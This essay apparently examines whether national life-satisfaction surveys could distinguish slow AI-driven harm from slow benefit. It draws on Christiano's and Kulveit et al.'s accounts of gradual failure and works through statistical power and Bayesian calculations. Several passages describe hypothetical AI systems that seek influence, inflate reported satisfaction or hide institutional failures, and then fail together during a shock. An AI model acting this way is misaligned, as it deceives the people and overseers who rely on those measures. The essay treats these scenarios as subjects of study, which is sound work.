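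Stevenson also draws on the history of household appliances. When washing machines and vacuum cleaners arrived, women did not at first gain much free time, because people began to expect cleaner houses and more elaborate meals. In 1965, American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework, more than mothers and fathers together spend now. Stevenson expects AI to affect office work in the same way at first, with more output and higher standards before any gain in leisure. This resembles rising aspirations, except that employers and customers would also raise the standards.

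The other episode is early industrial Britain. Between 1760 and 1840, output per person rose while workers' wages stagnated or barely grew, which economic historians call the Engels pause. Life expectancy in England and Wales hardly improved until the 1870s. A typical person born as the new machines spread had stopped working before people like them gained anything. Nobody surveyed wellbeing then, but a flat average over those eighty years of growth might have looked like the Easterlin paradox, though the explanation would have been simpler because most people had not become richer.

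## Can wellbeing data tell slow AI failure from slow AI success?

Countries adopting AI today, unlike Britain in 1800, already ask people every year how satisfied they are. If average satisfaction stayed flat for twenty years while AI systems took over much of the work, people who expected slow harm and people who expected slow improvement could both claim that the result fit their view. To judge those claims, we would need to know what a slow failure should look like.

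### Two accounts of slow failure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes how AI could lead to catastrophe without a sudden takeover. Trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. In his account, AI makes trial and error far more powerful, which gives easily measured goals an even larger advantage over the rest.

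Companies, police forces and governments then pursue measurable proxies for what people care about. This works reasonably well at first, but a police force that uses AI to make citizens feel safe may eventually find it easier to hide its failures and suppress complaints than to prevent crime. For a while people notice such problems and choose better proxies, until the system becomes too complicated for them to correct.

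Christiano expects people to get richer for a while, but he also expects well-informed people to disagree about whether things are going well. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. The second half of his essay also describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves. They make themselves useful until a shock such as a war or cyberattack, when many of them stop behaving as intended at once.

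*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on them. Firms need workers, and workers' wages pay for most of what firms sell. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI can do all this more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people, even if every AI system only does what its user asks. Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they depend less on taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

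Kulveit and colleagues think that a healthy state could make matters worse by trying to correct a failing economy. If it shares out the profits of AI among people without work, those people rely on a government that no longer depends on them.

Some replies accept most of this. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment the default outcome even if engineers learn to make AI follow its users' wishes, and he doubts that humans would survive it for long. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes, agrees about culture in particular. Until now, cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, but they would no longer have to once AI did the work.

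Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is more critical, objecting that accounts of this kind include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and so show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people respond to what they think is happening. For example, customers who wrongly believe their bank is failing can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could likewise provoke conflict and change the outcome long before the feared event.

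The objection is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect competition to overcome it, because firms and countries that keep humans in charge would lose ground to those that don't. Christiano also expects populist movements to arise and some states to slow AI down and fall behind. Neither account provides a way to estimate how strong the resistance would be.

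### What would happen to life satisfaction?

Neither account includes a forecast of average life satisfaction, but each has implications for it.

Christiano lists reported life satisfaction as an easily measured goal and contrasts it with "actually helping me live a good life". If AI systems pursued reported satisfaction in the way he describes, scores would rise without lives getting better. Adaptation is a different problem, because it keeps scores flat while lives change.

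Governments have already begun to use life satisfaction as a target. Prati and Senik mention that the British Treasury encourages officials to assess policies by their effect on it. Suppose a government used AI to search thousands of policies for those that raised the score most. The AI might find better treatment for depression. It might also find that people give higher answers on Fridays, or after reading a leaflet about how much worse life is abroad. Moving the survey to Fridays would raise the score without making anyone feel better. The leaflet might make people more satisfied without improving their lives, just as hiding crime can make people feel safe without reducing it.

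AI systems that seek influence could also raise life satisfaction scores. In Christiano's story, they start by providing useful services and may try to make people happy, since that helps them gain trust. Scores could then rise until the breakdown, and surveys would show the harm only afterwards.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people remain well off through investments, welfare payments or a basic income, but a growing share of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. Their quality of life need not fall below today's level, so average satisfaction could stay flat or rise. Kulveit and colleagues would still regard this as an enormous loss, because people could no longer decide what to do with the world's resources.

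In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Wellbeing scores should then fall sharply, since people adapt little to poverty, though cheap compensations such as absorbing virtual worlds or drugs that make it easy to feel good might soften the fall. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages grow at first and then collapse before AI has automated all the work. In a country that followed this path, satisfaction might rise for years and fall only after people had lost much of their power to respond.

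AI could also change the standards by which people judge their lives. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. If AI systems wrote most of the stories, news and advice that children grew up with, a generation might expect less company or less say in public life than its parents had, and still rate its life as highly as they did. Its members would not have had to get used to a loss, because they would never have known anything else.

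### Does a flat average count against slow harm?

If a country's average life satisfaction stayed at 7.0 through twenty years of AI, AI could still be making people's lives worse. People can get used to harm, or come to judge their lives by a lower standard, as Ukrainians may have done during the invasion.

But people get used to benefits too, as Easterlin originally argued, so if a flat average can hide slow harm, it could also hide slow improvement. Prati and Senik's corrected scores show gains in the United States and losses in Ukraine behind nearly level averages. Their evidence comes from prosperity, a pandemic and a war, so applying it to AI is a further step, but a reasonable one if the same people answer the same question.

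How far a flat average should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was in each case:

odds of success afterwards = odds of success before × (probability of a flat average under success ÷ probability of a flat average under failure)

The probabilities in the table are invented. Each column describes what might happen to the average over twenty years.

| Average | Slow success | Slow failure, people adapt to harm as they do to gains | Slow failure, harm shows more readily | Slow failure, AI inflates the scores |
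|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Flat | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Falls | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

If people adapt equally to harm and to gains, the probability of a flat average is 0.8 under both failure and success, so seeing one is no reason to change an estimate of either. If harm shows more readily, the probability under failure falls to 0.5, and a flat average favours success by 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6 to 1. Someone who had put the chance of failure at 50% should then lower it to 38%. Someone who started at 20% should go down to about 14%, and someone who started at 80% to about 71%, so neither should change their view of which outcome is more likely.

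In the last column, where AI inflates the scores, a rise is twice as likely under failure as under success, so an apparent improvement should make people more worried. A fall is between 2 and 9 times as likely under failure as under success in every version, though it is unlikely in most of them.

Harm from lost jobs and lost income probably shows more readily than gains do, because people recover poorly from both. There is much less evidence for losses that build up over decades, and hardly any for a loss of influence over society. A ratio between 1 and 1.6 seems defensible, which makes a flat average weak evidence that AI is not doing harm.

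More years of flat results would not add much evidence. If people adapted to a slow harm last year, they will probably adapt to it this year as well, so a tenth flat result was already likely after the first nine. Ten flat surveys would favour success by 1.6 to the tenth power, or about 110 to 1, only if each survey were an independent test.

### How long a slow change stays hidden

These ratios assume that researchers can tell a flat average from one that is slowly falling. With 1,000 respondents per survey and a standard deviation rounded up to 2 points, the margin of error for the difference between two surveys is 1.96 × 2 × √(2 / 1000), or about 0.18 points.

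If satisfaction falls by 0.01 points a year, the decline could stay hidden for about 18 years, by which time it would total about 0.18 points. On Easterlin and O'Connor's highest estimate, one extra percentage point of growth would raise happiness at the same rate, or one point in 100 years. So if AI added a percentage point to growth, the benefit could stay hidden just as long.

Reliable detection would take longer than 18 years. When the true change is exactly 0.18 points, sampling error leaves it undetected about half the time. For a four in five chance of detection, the change must reach about 0.25 points, which takes 25 years.

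If researchers fit a line through every annual survey instead of comparing the first with the last, they could detect the same trend in only 12 years, using 13 surveys. This works only if nothing else moves the average during those years, and a single recession could move it more than the trend does in a decade.

Pooling countries also helps. If 30 countries each interviewed 1,000 people, the margin of error for their combined average would shrink to about 0.03 points, and a fall of 0.01 a year would be detectable after just over three years. But pandemics and price rises would affect these countries together, as AI would, so a large sample could show that the average had fallen without showing why. And if scores stayed flat because people had adjusted their standards, even a perfect survey of every adult would show no change.

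Because of the margin of error, a flat result also can't rule out a slow trend. If a country surveys 1,000 people, repeats the survey ten years later and finds no difference, average wellbeing could still be rising or falling by up to 0.018 points a year. Over fifty years that would add up to 0.9 points, more than German men lost on average in their first year of unemployment.

### What each mechanism predicts

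The table shows how average life satisfaction would respond to four kinds of change under each explanation. The slow gain and the slow harm affect everyone equally.

| What people do | Slow gain | Slow harm | Gain for a few | Sudden harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by fixed standards | Steady rise | Steady fall | Small rise | Lasting fall |
| Adjust their aspirations fully | Small rise, then flat | Small fall, then flat | Small rise that fades | Deep dip, then recovery |
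| Compare themselves with others (β = α) | Flat | Flat | Fall | Flat if all suffer equally, otherwise usually a fall |
| Rescale their answers | Flat, though they feel better | Flat, though they feel worse | Flat or a fall, though nobody feels worse | Little change, as in Ukraine |
| Adapt to gains but not fully to losses | Small rise, then flat | Slow fall | Small rise that fades | Fall with partial recovery |
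| Give answers that AI has inflated | Rise | Flat or a rise | Rise | Smaller fall than the harm warrants |

Slow gains and slow harms look almost the same in average reported wellbeing if people adjust their aspirations, compare themselves with others or change how they use the response scale. The average distinguishes them only if people keep fixed standards or continue to mind losses. In practice, several of these probably happen together, which makes the average even harder to interpret. In a country where people partly adapt and partly compare themselves with others, a slow harm could shift the average by a few hundredths of a point a year.

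### Where gains and harms leave different traces

Researchers can look for situations where a harm would show up differently from a gain. Five seem worth considering, but each has a serious weakness.

In the aspiration model, a steady decline in circumstances lowers the wellbeing score a little and then leaves it flat, but an accelerating decline keeps lowering it. In one example, λ stays at 0.4, circumstances worsen by about 0.06 units in the first year, and the annual loss doubles every five years.

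| Year | Total loss in circumstances | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 15 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

Yearly surveys of 1,000 people would detect this within about five years, even though people eventually adapt completely. If gains grew at the same rate, the score would rise to 6.7. The case is not far-fetched, since AI development might accelerate.

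In this model, wellbeing scores fall both when life gets worse and when a long improvement slows down. Researchers would need other data, such as incomes or health, to tell which had happened.

Inequality is another clue, because average wellbeing may stay flat while some groups gain and others lose. If a fifth of the population gained 0.8 points from AI and everyone else lost 0.2, the overall average wouldn't change, but the separate averages for the two groups would. Two surveys of 1,000 people would be just large enough to detect both changes. Statistical offices could calculate these group averages cheaply with data they already have.

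Researchers would have to know in advance which groups to compare, because most national surveys interview new people each time and researchers can't look up afterwards who gained. They could group respondents by occupation, age or wealth, but if they try enough groupings, some will show a change by chance. Comparing groups also wouldn't detect a harm that lowered everyone's satisfaction by the same amount.

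People adapt poorly to some losses, such as unemployment. If AI put many people out of work, average wellbeing would probably fall and stay down. A rise of five percentage points in unemployment goes with a fall of about 0.2 points, which is just large enough to detect with two surveys of 1,000 people. But unemployment figures would show the harm sooner and more clearly. Kulveit and colleagues are most concerned about people losing influence over their society. Nobody knows whether people adapt to that loss, or whether most would notice it.

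Asking people about their past looks more promising. If their lives are getting worse and they judge the past by today's standards, they should rate it above the present even while their wellbeing scores stay flat. In the earlier example of a loss of 0.1 units a year, they would rate their lives five years ago half a point higher than their lives now, or nearly 0.4 points higher after allowing for memory bias. A single survey of 1,000 people could detect that gap if it varies between people no more than the scores themselves do.

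This test is useful even without settling whether the hedonic treadmill or rescaling is the right explanation. The remembered scores show whether circumstances have worsened if the treadmill explanation is right, and whether people feel worse if rescaling is right. Prati and Senik credit Kaiser (2022) with a simpler version, which asks people whether they are more satisfied than a year ago, less satisfied or about the same. The answers show the direction of change but not its size.

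The weak point of asking people whether life has improved is their memory. They might remember the years before AI as better than they were, just as French respondents seem to have misremembered 2020. Christiano expects much of the public to have a vague sense that something has gone wrong, which would show up in their answers. But he also expects institutions to produce "increasingly convincing narratives about where the world is going". People who believed those narratives might report that life had improved when it hadn't.

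Finally, researchers can compare people more exposed to AI with people less exposed, as Giuntella and colleagues did with German workers. A government could strengthen such a comparison by introducing an AI service, say in schools or job centres, in randomly chosen districts two years before the others.

As with the German workers, this comparison can't detect any effect that both groups share. If AI lowered everyone's satisfaction by 0.3 points and exposed people's by another 0.1, the estimate would be only 0.1. Kulveit and colleagues describe harms that work through the whole economy, culture and state, so those harms would also reach the districts still waiting for the service. People there might also feel left behind, which would lower their scores and make the service look better than it was.

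Statistical offices could combine these methods with the calibration questions that Benjamin and colleagues (2023) designed to correct for differences in how people use the scale. Prati and Senik note that Benjamin and colleagues were interested in differences between people, not over time. Asking the same calibration questions every few years might show whether people had started using the scale differently (rescaling), but not whether their aspirations had risen or fallen.

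### Can anyone test the story of slow failure?

Some version of slow failure fits any trend in average satisfaction. A fall could mean that AI is doing harm, a flat trend that people have adapted, and a rise that AI has inflated the scores. A critic could fairly ask what result would count against the slow-failure account.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and no testable ones about earlier systems. They also criticize Yudkowsky and Soares for explaining each new piece of evidence after the fact. Their criticism concerns sudden extinction, not gradual failure, but anyone who brought in adaptation only after seeing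 flat average wellbeing would deserve it too.

Commenters on the essay reply that many arguments about AI risk rest on logic, not observed cases, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are much more capable. That is a reasonable defence of worrying before there is any evidence, but the lack of evidence still doesn't support the worry. Adaptation explains why a flat wellbeing average doesn't refute slow harm, but it is no reason to believe in slow harm. The same is true of the claim that AI has greatly improved lives but everyone has got used to it.

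The charge is less damaging to Kulveit and colleagues than it may seem, because their main claim is about human influence. They propose measuring that influence directly, through AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, the share of popular culture that humans create, and the complexity of laws. They leave out life satisfaction, which makes sense if people could lose influence without becoming less satisfied. However, they set no thresholds for these measures. One reader discussing *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong wished for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims.

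To make the story testable, its defenders would have to state their predictions before the data arrive. Followers of Kulveit and colleagues could predict that governments will respond less to voters as tax revenue shifts from workers to AI, and that this will happen first in the countries where the shift goes furthest. If AI did most paid work for a decade or more and governments still answered to voters as much as before, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

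Followers of Christiano could predict that measures institutions try to improve will improve faster than similar measures that nobody targets. For example, reported crime would fall faster than the number of people who report being victims in an independent survey. Life satisfaction would rise faster than time spent with friends, or faster than we would expect from the remembered scores. This could be tested with today's AI systems, but only if statistical offices keep some questions that no ministry or company uses as a target.

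Anyone who claims that a flat wellbeing average hides slow harm because people have adapted should say beforehand how fast people adapt and what else we should see. If the claim is right, people should rate the past above the present, and a sudden harm should produce a dip and then a recovery. If people instead rated the past well below the present year after year, someone could still defend the claim by blaming false memories or manipulation, but each added explanation would make it less believable.

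Critics who take comfort from a flat average should also state how far it would have fallen if AI were doing harm, and check that the survey was large enough to detect the fall. Evidence about unemployment or poverty could support or undermine a claim like "at least 0.3 points within ten years", but not one as vague as "people would notice". Optimists who blame adaptation for the lack of visible gains should predict that people will rate the past below the present, by a margin that widens when AI speeds up progress.

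Jedlička's criticism implies that organised opposition should be strong enough to change how countries use AI, and that their paths should diverge as a result. If AI replaced most workers in most countries and nothing of the kind happened, he would be wrong about the missing feedback. His emphasis on expectations also makes the surveys harder to interpret. If people respond to what they think AI will do, fear could lower their satisfaction years before AI has harmed them, or hope could raise it. Surveys would then need to ask what people expect from AI as well as how satisfied they are, so that researchers could compare people who use the same tools but expect different futures.
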